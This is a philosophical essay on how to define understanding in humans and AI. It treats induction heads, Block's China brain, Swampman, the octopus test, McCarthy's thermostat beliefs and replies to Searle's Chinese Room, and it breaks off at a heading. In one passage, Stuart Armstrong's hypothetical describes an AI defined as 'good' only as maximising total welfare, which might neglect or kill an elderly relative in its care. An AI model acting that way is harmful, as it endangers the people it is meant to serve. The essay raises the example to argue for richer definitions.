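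*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) introduced the term "induction head" and described a mechanism. A head in an early layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so in "Clever Hans", the token "Hans" carries the mark "Clever". When "Clever" appears again, a head in a later layer gives most weight to the token with the matching mark and copies it. Alternatively, the early head passes on the position of the first "Clever", and the later head copies the token at the next position. On the mechanistic definition, an induction head is one that copies by either route.

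Olsson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), instead used a test in which the model receives a string of random tokens twice in a row. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it strongly weights the token that came next the first time and substantially raises that token's probability. The string is random so that grammar and general knowledge don't help.

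The two definitions pick out different sets of heads. The test doesn't measure how a head copies, so a head could pass using some third mechanism. Random strings are also a tiny part of what a model handles, and heads that pass often do other jobs on other text. In one small four-layer model, the same head continues repeated patterns in some contexts and roughly tracks the preceding token in others. A head could also use the right mechanism only for people's names, in which case it would score badly on random tokens.

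The test is much easier to apply than tracing a mechanism through a model, which is slow. But knowing the mechanism lets us predict more. If a head works by the first route, disabling the early head that marks the tokens should stop the copying, and we couldn't predict that from a high score alone. Someone who confuses the two definitions may find a dozen high-scoring heads and believe they know how the model works inside, when they have only measured what those heads do on random strings.

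Process definitions have their own weakness, since the theory behind them may be false. Chemists once defined fire as the escape of a substance called phlogiston from whatever was burning. There is no phlogiston, so by that definition nobody had ever seen a fire. People who defined fire as the hot, bright thing that cooks food didn't need to revise their definition. Nobody has a settled account of how humans understand things, so defining understanding by a particular process today carries a similar risk.

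Critics of outcome definitions object that they hide how the outcome arises. For example, some AI researchers define "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition is clear, but many technologies could have that effect under different political and economic conditions, so it gives researchers little idea of what to look for or when to expect it. This is a fair reason not to stop at the outcome, but it doesn't show that we should avoid starting there, because a clear outcome helps researchers search for the process that leads to it.

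Induction heads also show that it can be hard to decide which level a mechanism belongs to. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models and lists induction heads under implementation, the hardware level. But the rule they follow, "find the earlier match and copy what followed it", is an algorithm that a person could carry out by hand on a printed page.

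### How finely to specify the process

Block calls a theory of mind chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them, and liberal if it ascribes minds to things that lack them. A process definition can make either mistake. If understanding requires a particular pattern of activity in human neurons, no machine or Martian could understand anything. A definition based on the methods of human psychology can also be chauvinist. Block's Martians might rely on memory where we calculate, or reason from many axioms and few rules where we do the reverse, and the definition would still exclude them.

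The other extreme is to say that only the abstract pattern of states matters, and that anything can serve as an input or output. Block imagines a rich sheik who gains control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its finances so that certain quantities, however contrived, change in the same pattern as his own mental states. Block assumes that an economy could not have a mind. To exclude it, we have to say more about inputs and outputs, but if we require arms and legs we exclude snakes, and if we require nerve impulses we exclude machines. Block doubts that any description is specific enough to exclude the economy and general enough to include every creature with a mind.

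#### The nation of China

Block's best-known example of liberalism has ordinary inputs and outputs. The government of China agrees to carry out the functional organisation of a human mind for an hour. A billion citizens each get a two-way radio and one small job, which corresponds to a single entry in a table like the Coke machine's. Satellites show everyone a letter that stands for the current state. If the letter is G and input 17 arrives, one citizen sends output 191 and has the letter changed to M. The radios connect the citizens to an artificial body, which moves and talks as a person would. If the simple form of functionalism is correct, this system has the mental states of the person whose table it follows. Block thinks there is serious doubt that it has any mental states, and especially that it feels anything.

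One of several functionalist replies concerns the number of people needed. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland put it at 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ or more. Such numbers arise because a table has to cover every possible input pattern, and a system with a hundred million input lines, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰'¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Nobody can picture a crowd of that size, so our sense that it wouldn't have a mind may be weak evidence. Block could answer that he only needs the case to be possible in principle.

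Another reply is that we are prejudiced against minds that are slow, oddly shaped or spread over a wide area. Block partly agrees. He says that speed should not matter, since we might one day meet intelligent creatures we could communicate with only through time-lapse photography. He also concedes that a lump of grey matter seems no more likely to have feelings than a group of little men does. But he argues that we know brains can have feelings, because we have brains and feelings ourselves, and that we have no such evidence about the nation.

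Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can have parts that can feel pain in the same way. Block answers with a story about people smaller than electrons who fly tiny spaceships to imitate the particles of ordinary matter. You settle in their part of the universe, eat food grown there, and after a few years consist mostly of their ships. You would surely still think and feel. So having people as parts doesn't rule out having a mind, and a functionalist must either find a better reason to exclude the nation or accept that it has a mind.

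It may be easier to accept that the nation understands than that it feels pain. Block allows that a system organised according to the correct scientific psychology would share those of our mental states that psychology explains. If remembering something is storing a sentence-like item in the right way, and one of the little men stores the item, we have reason to say that the system remembers. The remaining doubt is whether the system has experiences. Someone who thinks that understanding does not require experience could therefore accept fairly easily that the nation understands what the artificial body hears.

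This still doesn't settle how detailed the description of the process should be. It could include only details that affect what a system would do in new cases. That would leave out the hardware and allow the Martians to count as understanding, but it would also bring the process definition very close to a results definition that covers a wide range of cases. The two would still disagree about machines like Block's conversation machine, whose stored replies cover the entire range. To deny that such a machine understands, a defender of the process definition has to explain what is wrong with retrieval in itself.

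### Working out the process from the outputs

After choosing a level, one still has to find out which process a system uses, often with little evidence except its outputs. Outputs can be surprisingly good evidence because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. In 1976, he and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, but experiments on what people see convinced them that the brain does not use it. They published a replacement in 1979, and the best evidence for it came from the same kind of experiment.

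Ku and colleagues describe a similar clue from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. A procedure that counted the letters one by one would do about equally well on both. The number 30 is more common in written text, and researchers had predicted such errors because training rewards a model for predicting likely text.

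Outputs can rule out a process more easily than they can confirm one. For decades, psychologists took certain patterns in human behaviour as evidence that people think by applying rules to symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that much of this evidence is no longer convincing, because modern neural networks show similar behaviour. If two different processes can produce the same pattern, we cannot tell from the pattern alone which one is at work.

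Grzankowski points out that when a crow bends a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle, we know from biology that its brain is similar to ours in important ways, which makes it more likely that something intelligent is going on. With a language model, researchers have to examine the internal workings directly instead, but Chen and colleagues warn that the available techniques apply only under limited conditions and can be unreliable.

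The process definition can reasonably be defended against supporters of the results definition, who may ask what it achieves if people end up applying it by looking at outputs. Being unable to observe a process makes verdicts about understanding less certain, but it doesn't make the definition wrong. Scientists often infer things they can't observe from their effects. Gregor Mendel counted the offspring of pea plants and worked out that the plants inherit separate factors, long before anyone could see a gene, and genes were more than patterns in his counts.

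### Where the ability came from

The process that produces an answer happens when somebody asks the question, but the causal history of the ability may have ended years earlier. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". Its outputs and inner workings show which pictures it puts in that class. Its training can explain why the class is about strawberries, because people gave that label to photographs of strawberries.

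#### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson described a case in which two beings differ only in their history. Lightning strikes a swamp and destroys Davidson, and at the same moment, by coincidence, a nearby dead tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and carries on writing philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference, and every process in its brain is the same as in Davidson's. Davidson held that Swampman does not recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and does not mean anything by the word "house", because it never learned the word from houses.

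The claim about the friends is hard to deny. Block similarly argues that a newly created duplicate of someone who had a bar mitzvah cannot remember the event, since the duplicate was never there, and he restricts functionalism to mental states that do not depend on such facts. The claim about meaning is more controversial. If somebody asked Swampman to divide 952 by 7, it would get 136 by the right steps and could explain each one. It seems strange to say that it doesn't understand division just because it never went to school. History may well help determine which people and things a thought is about without being necessary for understanding in general.

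Some philosophers have a principled reason for requiring a history. On Fred Dretske's account, as Grzankowski explains it, an internal state represents ripe fruit if it reliably occurs when fruit is near and learning or evolution has made it trigger reaching because of that connection. Swampman has the same internal states as Davidson, but neither has selected them for what they indicate, so on this account they do not yet represent anything.

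#### Symbol grounding and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a related problem in 1990, known as the symbol grounding problem. He asked how symbols in a system could mean something to the system itself. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find that every entry led only to more symbols, and would never learn what any of them stood for. Harnad proposed that some symbols must connect to an ability to pick out things with the senses. A system that can recognise horses and stripes can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse.

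This requirement concerns present abilities more than the past. Swampman meets it, because it could sort zebras from horses on its first visit to a zoo. So someone can insist on a connection to the world without agreeing with Davidson.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in a 2020 thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things they write about, but it becomes very good at predicting how one of them will respond to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It manages small talk, but Bender and Koller argue that it could not give useful advice if the other person reported that a bear was attacking and asked how to make a weapon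 out of some sticks.

The octopus example combines a prediction about outputs with a claim about meaning. The prediction depends on how much the octopus has read. Two castaways may never have discussed bears, but a language model trains on many accounts of animals and weapons and can offer sensible advice. The claim about meaning is that the octopus doesn't understand its replies, even when they are good. Grzankowski notes that the octopus learns as it goes, so it isn't following a fixed script. In his view, it seems to lack any sensitivity to what the signals mean, as opposed to which signals usually follow which.

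One reply is that the octopus is linked to coconuts through the castaways. Chen and colleagues make this argument about language models. We can talk about Napoleon without having met him because we learned his name through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. A model trained on human writing is at the end of a similar chain, since at least some of the writers had the right connection to the things they described. Critics answer that a proper connection also requires contact through the senses and movement, or an intention to communicate, and they think language models lack these.

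The reply is convincing about reference, which is what a word picks out, but less convincing about understanding. A child who overhears the word "quark" and asks what quarks are is already referring to quarks, but understands almost nothing about them. If the octopus is in the child's position, the chain through the castaways makes its messages about coconuts, but doesn't settle what the octopus understands about them.

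Chen and colleagues point out that training a system on text written by other machines can improve its outputs but weakens the chain connecting it to the real world. Someone who makes understanding depend on the strength of that connection may have to say that the system understands less as its answers get better.

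## Understanding as something the entity has inside

Some dolls say "ouch" when a child squeezes them, but nobody thinks the squeezing is cruel. If the manufacturer added tears and a limp, the doll would be more convincing, but we wouldn't think it was any closer to being in pain. Pain seems to be something inside a creature that usually causes behavior such as crying and limping, and the behavior can happen without it.

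The properties definition treats understanding the same way, which helps with two cases that are difficult for the results definition. Block's conversation machine can give sensible replies and still lack understanding, because nothing inside it matches what a speaker has inside. The paralysed patient understands her doctors because she has the right thing inside, even though she can't answer.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the American computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) gives a more everyday example of a thought that doesn't show. Someone may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. He also imagines a determined behaviourist trying to work out how a computer operates. He argues that the behaviourist would do better to suppose that the machine contains a memory, an arithmetic unit and a control structure, and then test the predictions that follow from these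 assumptions together, because defining each of the machine's qualities by its behaviour would fail.

The doll example, like Putnam's super-Spartans, works better as an argument about pain than about understanding. Anyone who holds the properties definition still has to say which property understanding is.

### The candidate properties

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several properties as the mark of understanding, and whether an entity qualifies can depend on which property is used. The table shows whether EQUATION, the program that calculates distance from a formula, and a dog that is good at catching dropped balls would each count as understanding falling objects under five of these properties.

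| Required property | What it means here | EQUATION | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Its internal states are about falling objects | Disputed | Yes |
| Structured representation | Something inside it preserves how distance depends on time | Yes | Unclear |
| Connected beliefs | Its beliefs about falling affect its other beliefs | No | To some extent |
| Phenomenal experience | It feels like something to be in the relevant state | No sign of it | Very probably |
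| The brain's causal powers | It has whatever in a brain's biology produces mental states | No | Yes |

The first entry for EQUATION is disputed because Searle holds that any intentionality a computer appears to have exists only in the minds of the people who program and use it. On this view, EQUATION's formula is about falling objects only because physicists read it that way. Searle thinks we have good reason to ascribe intentionality to dogs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us.

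Some proposals are hard to place in the table. In *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) hold that a machine must combine rules with "intuitions" to understand, and that no machine can understand if meaning can't be reduced to rules for handling signs. An intuition might be a representation, an experience or something else, and we can't look for one in a machine until we know which.

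### Searle on the powers of the brain

Searle uses the Chinese Room to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding, and concludes that understanding must come from the brain's physical and chemical structure, the last candidate in the table. He compares this with photosynthesis, which a computer could model accurately in every detail without making any sugar.

Searle allows that Martians might understand things with brains made of different stuff, and says this is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. He also accepts that an artificial nervous system could think if it were enough like ours.

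Searle doesn't say what these causal powers are. We know what photosynthesis produces, so we can check whether some other chemistry produces it too, but people disagree about what the product is in the case of understanding. *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (Kim, 2026) presses this objection. If the relevant power is the power to produce experience, Searle is making a claim about consciousness and needs a further argument that understanding requires it. If it is the power to represent the structure of the world, there is evidence that machines without brains can do that. If he means both, "causal powers" combines properties that can occur separately.

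### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

McCarthy claimed that even thermostats can have beliefs. The thermostat in his example turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the set temperature, off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves the heating alone. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about the weather, who won the Battle of Waterloo or its own beliefs. McCarthy doesn't even say that it understands the concept "too cold", since those words belong to our language, not the thermostat's.

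He admits that the claim is partly a provocation, and that we can understand a thermostat well without it. But he found this way of talking useful when his house was too hot upstairs. He reasoned that either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. In fact, neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck.

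Searle replied that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, that the study of the mind starts with facts like these, and that any theory that implies otherwise is false. He asked his readers to think hard about what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. If McCarthy were right, Searle argued, minds would be everywhere, and AI research could not explain what distinguishes a mind from a liver.

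McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, denied that this follows. He held that a system has beliefs only if ascribing them is the best way to express what someone knows about it. The beliefs must also be reasonably consistent, change sensibly as new information arrives, help to explain what the system does, and be no more numerous than the explanation needs. A stone therefore has none, but a thermostat sometimes qualifies, as when we tell a child that holding a candle under it will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to count nothing or a single thing, but McCarthy (1983) later wrote that leaving out the easy cases would be like starting the number system with two.

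McCarthy also prefers to define belief mainly by a machine's internal states. He and Searle disagree about how much has to be inside, not about whether to use a results or a properties definition.

Searle does have a good objection to McCarthy's test: having a mind can't depend on the observer. Otherwise, anyone could decide that hurricanes have minds and people don't. The child with the candle may need to talk about the thermostat's beliefs, but an engineer with a wiring diagram doesn't, and it would be odd if the thermostat had beliefs for one and not the other. McCarthy could reply that thermostats measure temperature in many ways, and that the three beliefs describe something they have in common, which no single wiring diagram shows.

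#### Narrow and broad definitions

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong reads McCarthy and Searle as using different definitions of belief. McCarthy's is narrow and keeps a single feature, namely that something inside the agent varies with whether a proposition is true. Searle's is broad and keeps the many features that accompany belief in humans, which we seldom list but rely on when we predict what a believer will do. Armstrong thinks that ending the argument by saying that thermostats have "simplified beliefs" and people have "human-like beliefs" would miss something.

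The candle example shows why this matters. A caretaker who believed the room was hot might well change their mind when told about the candle, and become suspicious the third time it happened. A child who hears that the thermostat "thinks" the room is hot will correctly predict that the heating will go off, but she will be wrong if she expects the thermostat to do either of these things.

Armstrong gives the example of an AI whose makers promise that it is good. Someone deciding whether to let it look after an elderly relative will probably assume that it is also kind, loyal and honest, because good people usually are. But if its makers defined goodness narrowly, as maximising everyone's total welfare, the AI might neglect the relative, or even kill them, whenever that benefited others more than it harmed the relative. In ordinary situations, most people who are good by one definition are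 also good by the other, so the difference may go unnoticed until an unusual situation arises. If the makers had deliberately kept traits such as kindness and loyalty in their definition, the AI would be more likely to meet our expectations of good people.

Armstrong concludes that Searle was right to resist McCarthy's definition, because a machine that met it might have few of the other abilities we expect of something with beliefs. He thinks that the more items on Searle's list a machine has, the more likely it is to reason as people do, though he doesn't think it needs them all. He also cites the failure of symbolic AI, which relied on hand-written rules, but that failure had many possible causes, so it is weak evidence about a definition of belief.

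The argument about unfamiliar cases is much stronger. But it is about prediction, so someone who holds the results definition could accept all of it and say the thermostat has no beliefs because it would not behave as believers do. Armstrong gives us a reason to care about the features on Searle's list but doesn't show that they matter apart from their effects on behaviour.

### Whether understanding needs consciousness

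Chen and colleagues report that philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. Earlier writers tended to dismiss the idea that it does, but some recent ones argue that understanding needs something like the conscious experience of imagining.

The philosopher David Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, begins by distinguishing believing a fact from grasping it. In his example, Jane has smoked for over fifteen years and knows all about the dangers, but she gives up only when a colleague who smokes gets lung cancer. Bourget argues that she has learned nothing new about the risks but now grasps them. Many people know that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, but grasp it better after picturing a basketball next to an apple seed. Someone can also check every step of a proof several times before seeing why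 the conclusion follows.

Bourget considers whether grasping a fact might consist in being able to use it in reasoning and decisions, or in a kind of conscious experience. He favours experience, as does McSweeney in *Why Mary Left Her Room*. The title refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. It seems that she won't grasp what red is like until she leaves and sees it. Bourget also quotes Knut Nordby, who was completely colour-blind and had studied the physics and physiology of colour. Nordby wrote that none of this knowledge could help him "to understand the true nature of colours".

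Other philosophers do not think understanding requires experience. Stephen Grimm has analysed understanding as a kind of knowledge that involves seeing how things depend on one another, and Kim notes that something without experience could in principle have such knowledge. Block holds that thought, reasoning, memory and decision can occur unconsciously. Chen and colleagues add that, even in humans, the feeling of understanding is not a reliable sign of actual understanding.

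Jane's case fits the view that grasping is about use at least as well as it fits Bourget's, because the obvious change is that her belief began to affect what she did. Mary's case supports Bourget better. But Mary fails to understand how red looks, which is itself an experience, and it doesn't follow that anyone needs a special experience to understand tax law. Whether understanding requires a special experience may therefore depend on the subject, T.

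Bourget also applies his view to people, arguing that with large numbers we mostly grasp numerals and the rules for handling them, and hardly grasp the numbers themselves. Most of us can see at once that 7 × 100 = 700. The same fact in binary is 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, which is much less obvious even to someone who knows the notation. Bourget says the two should be equally easy if we were grasping the numbers. If he is right, an accountant who adds up a company's debts is largely following rules for symbols. It seems more plausible that she understands the accounts without fully grasping the numbers than that she doesn't understand them.

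### Three dimensions of understanding

Kim suggests that people disagree partly because they treat understanding as a single thing, which a system either has or lacks. The proposal replaces the yes-or-no answer with a profile:

U = (S, M, P)

S is the structural dimension, which is the degree to which relations inside the system match relations in the world. For any two things A and B, this means roughly that

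similarity between the system's representations of A and B ≈ similarity between A and B

If the things are cities and similarity means closeness, a system does well when its representation of Paris is nearer to that of Brussels than to that of Athens. M is self-modelling, the degree to which the system can access its own internal states, so that its reports about them change when the states do. P is phenomenal experience.

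A system can have some of these and lack others. A skilled chess player who grasps the structure of a position at a glance but can't explain the judgment has high S and low M. A honeybee has moderate S because its dance encodes the distance, direction and quality of a food source, but nobody knows whether the bee experiences anything. Kim rates today's language models high on S and limited on M, partly because of experiments on their reports about their own states, and treats their P as unknown rather than zero. The dimensions are not fully independent, since a system with no internal structure would have little to report.

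These profiles can help people identify what they disagree about. Two people might give a language model the same S and M and differ only over whether P matters. But they can't use the scheme to decide who is right, and Kim leaves open whether S and M would be enough for understanding without P. Dennett's view that comprehension is built from many competences, with no extra ingredient, implies that S and M could be enough.

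### Properties that do no work

A system might also contain the right structure and never use it. Chen and colleagues' example was a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who misapplies it. According to the law, the force between two objects is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the force to a quarter. Suppose the person says that it halves, and gets every other question about gravity wrong as well. The encoded law does nothing for him, and it would be strange to say that he understands gravitation because a scan can detect it.

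McCarthy describes a similar-looking case that seems to deserve a different verdict. Someone has cut the wires between a thermostat and the furnace, so the thermostat's readings no longer affect the heating. McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, partly because saying so might help whoever comes to fix it.

The cases may differ in where the connection is broken. Reconnecting the wires would make the thermostat work as it did before, just as repairing the paralysed patient's nerves would let her speak. In the man's case, the law is cut off from the rest of his thinking, and connecting it would amount to teaching him physics. Someone who holds the properties definition can therefore require that the entity's own reasoning be able to use the feature, and still allow for a damaged output. This gives up the pure form of the definition, as does requiring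 that the feature affect behaviour. Chen and colleagues ask whether the behaviour requirement reintroduces the ability-based account.

The objection is harder to answer when the property does not help explain behaviour. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco conclude that we can explain the intelligent things machines do without attributing understanding to them. If they are right, a machine could gain or lose understanding, in their sense, without working any better or worse. A doctor choosing a diagnostic program would then have little reason to care whether it understood medicine.

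### Properties that nobody can measure

Chen and colleagues say there is no widely accepted account of experience or of how to measure it. The problem may last because our limited access to consciousness may make it hard to decide between competing theories of it, as McKilliam (2025) points out in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*.

Experience could still be part of what understanding is even if nobody else can detect it, just as a process could be even if nobody can observe it. A will is invalid if somebody forced its author to sign it, even if there were no witnesses and no court will ever find out. Searle gives a similar answer to people who ask how he knows that anyone else understands Chinese. He says the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says that they understand, not how he knows that they do.

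Because of this difficulty, though, someone who requires experience may have to say "I don't know" about many of the cases that people most want to settle. Courts have rules about what to presume when they can't tell whether someone signed freely, but there is no agreed presumption about experience in machines. People who are sure that machines don't understand because they lack experience need evidence too. They can point out that machines are not made of similar stuff to us, whereas Searle ascribed mental states to dogs partly because dogs are made of similar stuff. This difference is some evidence that machines lack experience, but its strength depends on how much the stuff matters.

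### Lists drawn from human beings

McCarthy (1983) observed that if we defined mind by most of the qualities of the human mind, we would conclude at once that present machines have no minds. We would then learn nothing more about the machines. He preferred to consider one quality at a time, and in 1979 he had declined even to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X". A list taken from humans could also wrongly exclude other minds. A Martian who calmly assigned a probability to every claim might have no anxious or superstitious beliefs but still understand physics better than we do.

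People also often base such lists on an idealised picture of humans. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who calls this problem "anthropofabulation" and recommends borrowing from comparative psychology, where researchers try to design tests that are fair to each species.

Critics can also lengthen the list whenever a machine meets it. If a machine has connected beliefs, they can demand beliefs about its beliefs, and then a sense of humour, so that no machine ever qualifies.

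But adding a requirement is sometimes legitimate. McCarthy himself notes that scientists who define length by a platinum bar will later accept a better definition, which they wouldn't do if they had meant the bar itself by "length." If a machine meets our definition of understanding but plainly doesn't understand, we may have left something out. One reasonable check is whether the new requirement holds for people who clearly do understand. Requiring X to explain its own reasoning fails, because it would exclude Kim's chess player. Requiring X's beliefs to affect one another passes. But passing isn't enough to show that a requirement belongs in the definition, because people who understand also share traits that are irrelevant to understanding, such as having a liver.

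## How each definition judges the Chinese Room

Searle used the Chinese Room to argue against strong AI, his name for the view that a computer running the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. He had no objection to weak AI, which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind. To explain Schank's programs, Searle gives the example of a story in which a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. One of these programs could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, even though the story doesn't say so. Supporters of strong AI took such answers to mean that the program understood the story.

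People who disagree about whether the room understands Chinese are sometimes judging different things. Some judge only the man, while others judge the man together with his rulebook, paper and stored symbols. Several replies to Searle depend on this difference.

### The argument in premises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the 1980 argument roughly as follows:

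1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle's argument has to work for every program, not just Schank's. He thinks it does, because a person could follow any set of formal rules without understanding anything. This scope makes it more ambitious than Block's argument about the conversation machine. Searle also claims that computers have no understanding at all, not just poor understanding. He says he understands French less well than English, and German less well still, but he compares a computer's understanding to his understanding of Chinese, which is zero.

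In 1984 he gave a more general version:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic, which means that they deal with symbols only by their shapes.
2. Human minds have semantic contents, such as the belief that it is raining.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantic content nor is sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

The claim about syntax relies on the Chinese Room itself for support, so anyone who rejects Searle's conclusion about the room can reject this version too.

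Some critics deny that programs are purely formal once they are running. Dennett points out that a program lying on a shelf can't even add, whereas a running program is a series of physical events with physical effects. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle has the reasonable answer that following the recipe with cement instead of flour wouldn't make a cake. He could say that if a running program did understand, this would be partly because of whatever was running it. But the parody does show that we need a further argument to get from "the program is only symbols" to "the machine running it understands nothing".

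### The systems reply and the man who memorises the rulebook

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of the system that does. On this view, Searle, sitting in the room, is therefore not the thing that runs the program. Schmied (2004), in *Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room*, suggests testing this by taking the program out of the room. The man is unchanged but the correct answers stop, so they were the room's answers rather than his.

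Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and the stored symbols and do all the calculations in his head, without the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know that the story is about a hamburger. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

This conclusion depends on the principle that a part of a person can't understand something that the person doesn't. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives a reason to doubt it. Parts of our brains may solve the tensor equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although few cricketers could solve them. Perhaps a part of the man could likewise understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Block and the philosopher David Cole compare the man who has memorised the rules to someone with two personalities, one that speaks only English and one that speaks only Chinese.

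Schmied argues that the man now speaks Chinese, and that Searle gives no independent reason to deny that he understands it. This is too quick. Searle's reason is that the man doesn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" refers to, and we could test that. If someone asked him in Chinese to pass the hamburger on the table, he would produce a sensible reply and leave the hamburger where it was. He couldn't say in English what the story was about, either. An ordinary bilingual person could do both. So someone who holds the results definition can agree with Searle about this man, provided that the stated range includes translation or action as well as conversation. (This may be unfair to the Chinese-speaking part of him, since people who speak only Chinese can't translate into English.)

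Searle also objects that the systems reply would imply that our stomachs understand things, because we can describe a stomach as processing information. He rejects the answer that the stomach takes in food rather than information, since the Chinese symbols contain information only for the people who interpret them. This objection seems weak, because anyone who wanted to read answers about the burnt hamburger off the state of a stomach would have to work out the answers first and then choose an interpretation to match. People outside the room can read its answers using the ordinary meanings of Chinese words, and they may learn something from them.

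The systems reply is right that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nothing else in the room understands it. But the reply gives no reason to think the room understands. Searle is right that a supporter who points only to the program and its good answers assumes the point in dispute.

### The virtual mind reply

The virtual mind reply denies the first premise of the 1980 argument, which is that if strong AI is true, the system running the program understands. Running the program might instead create a mind distinct from both the man and the whole system. Similarly, a games console can run a character who knows the way out of a maze, though we wouldn't say the console knows it.

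Cole imagines people outside the room asking in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle's own height or breakfast. The program might also answer questions in Korean, with a different life story, and each of the two speakers might deny knowing the other's language. The man and his books would then produce two sets of answers that couldn't both be true of one person.

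This is a good argument that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it isn't Searle. If that's right, his failure to understand is little evidence that no one there does. It is a weaker argument that a mind that understands Chinese exists there at all. A novelist can give two characters different heights, breakfasts and languages without creating two extra minds. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the novelist, unlike Searle, understands the characters' lines.

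The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that the man's work could produce a disembodied understanding that doesn't affect his own consciousness at all. Cole challenges this intuition by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious and aware of what it is doing. The neurons would find it just as implausible that together they produced someone who understood English. If they would be wrong, we shouldn't put much trust in the same reaction from the man in the room.

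### Robots and simulated brains

The robot reply proposes putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to things like hamburgers as well as to other symbols. The reply claims only that a computer with the right connections to the world would be less ignorant than the man in the room, which is compatible with all of Searle's premises. This idea is close to Harnad's on symbol grounding.

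Searle replies that the robot reply already concedes his main point, since it adds something to the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that this shows only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong sort of connection between symbols and the world, which leaves open whether another sort would work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the robot smashed up Tokyo while Searle followed his rules, he wouldn't be guilty of anything, because he wouldn't be the agent. What he knows may therefore be a poor guide to what the robot knows. The robot reply fails as a defence of strong AI, because it gives up the claim that the program is sufficient for understanding, but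 Searle's rejoinder doesn't rule out machines that understand.

In the brain simulator reply, a program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering questions about a story. Supporters of the reply say that running this program must produce understanding, even if running simpler programs does not. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes produce the right Chinese answers, but Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. He argues that the simulation copies only the formal pattern of the brain's activity, and compares it to a simulated rainstorm, which does not get anyone wet.

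Searle now relies on our sense that plumbing can't understand anything, rather than on what the man knows. That sense may be unreliable, because a single neuron doesn't understand anything either. The rainstorm comparison is also less decisive than it looks, because although a simulated storm isn't wet, a simulated pocket calculator does add. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition.

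A variation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the difficulty worse. A disease destroys Otto's neurons one by one, and surgeons replace each with an artificial neuron that Searle operates by radio, following a program. If every replacement does exactly what the original did, Otto keeps talking as before. Searle would have to say that Otto gradually stops understanding English but never mentions it, since mentioning it would change his behaviour. That is consistent, and someone who thinks the brain's chemistry is essential may accept it. Someone who defines understanding by process will find it much harder to accept, if the operations that matter are the ones neurons perform.

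### The other minds reply

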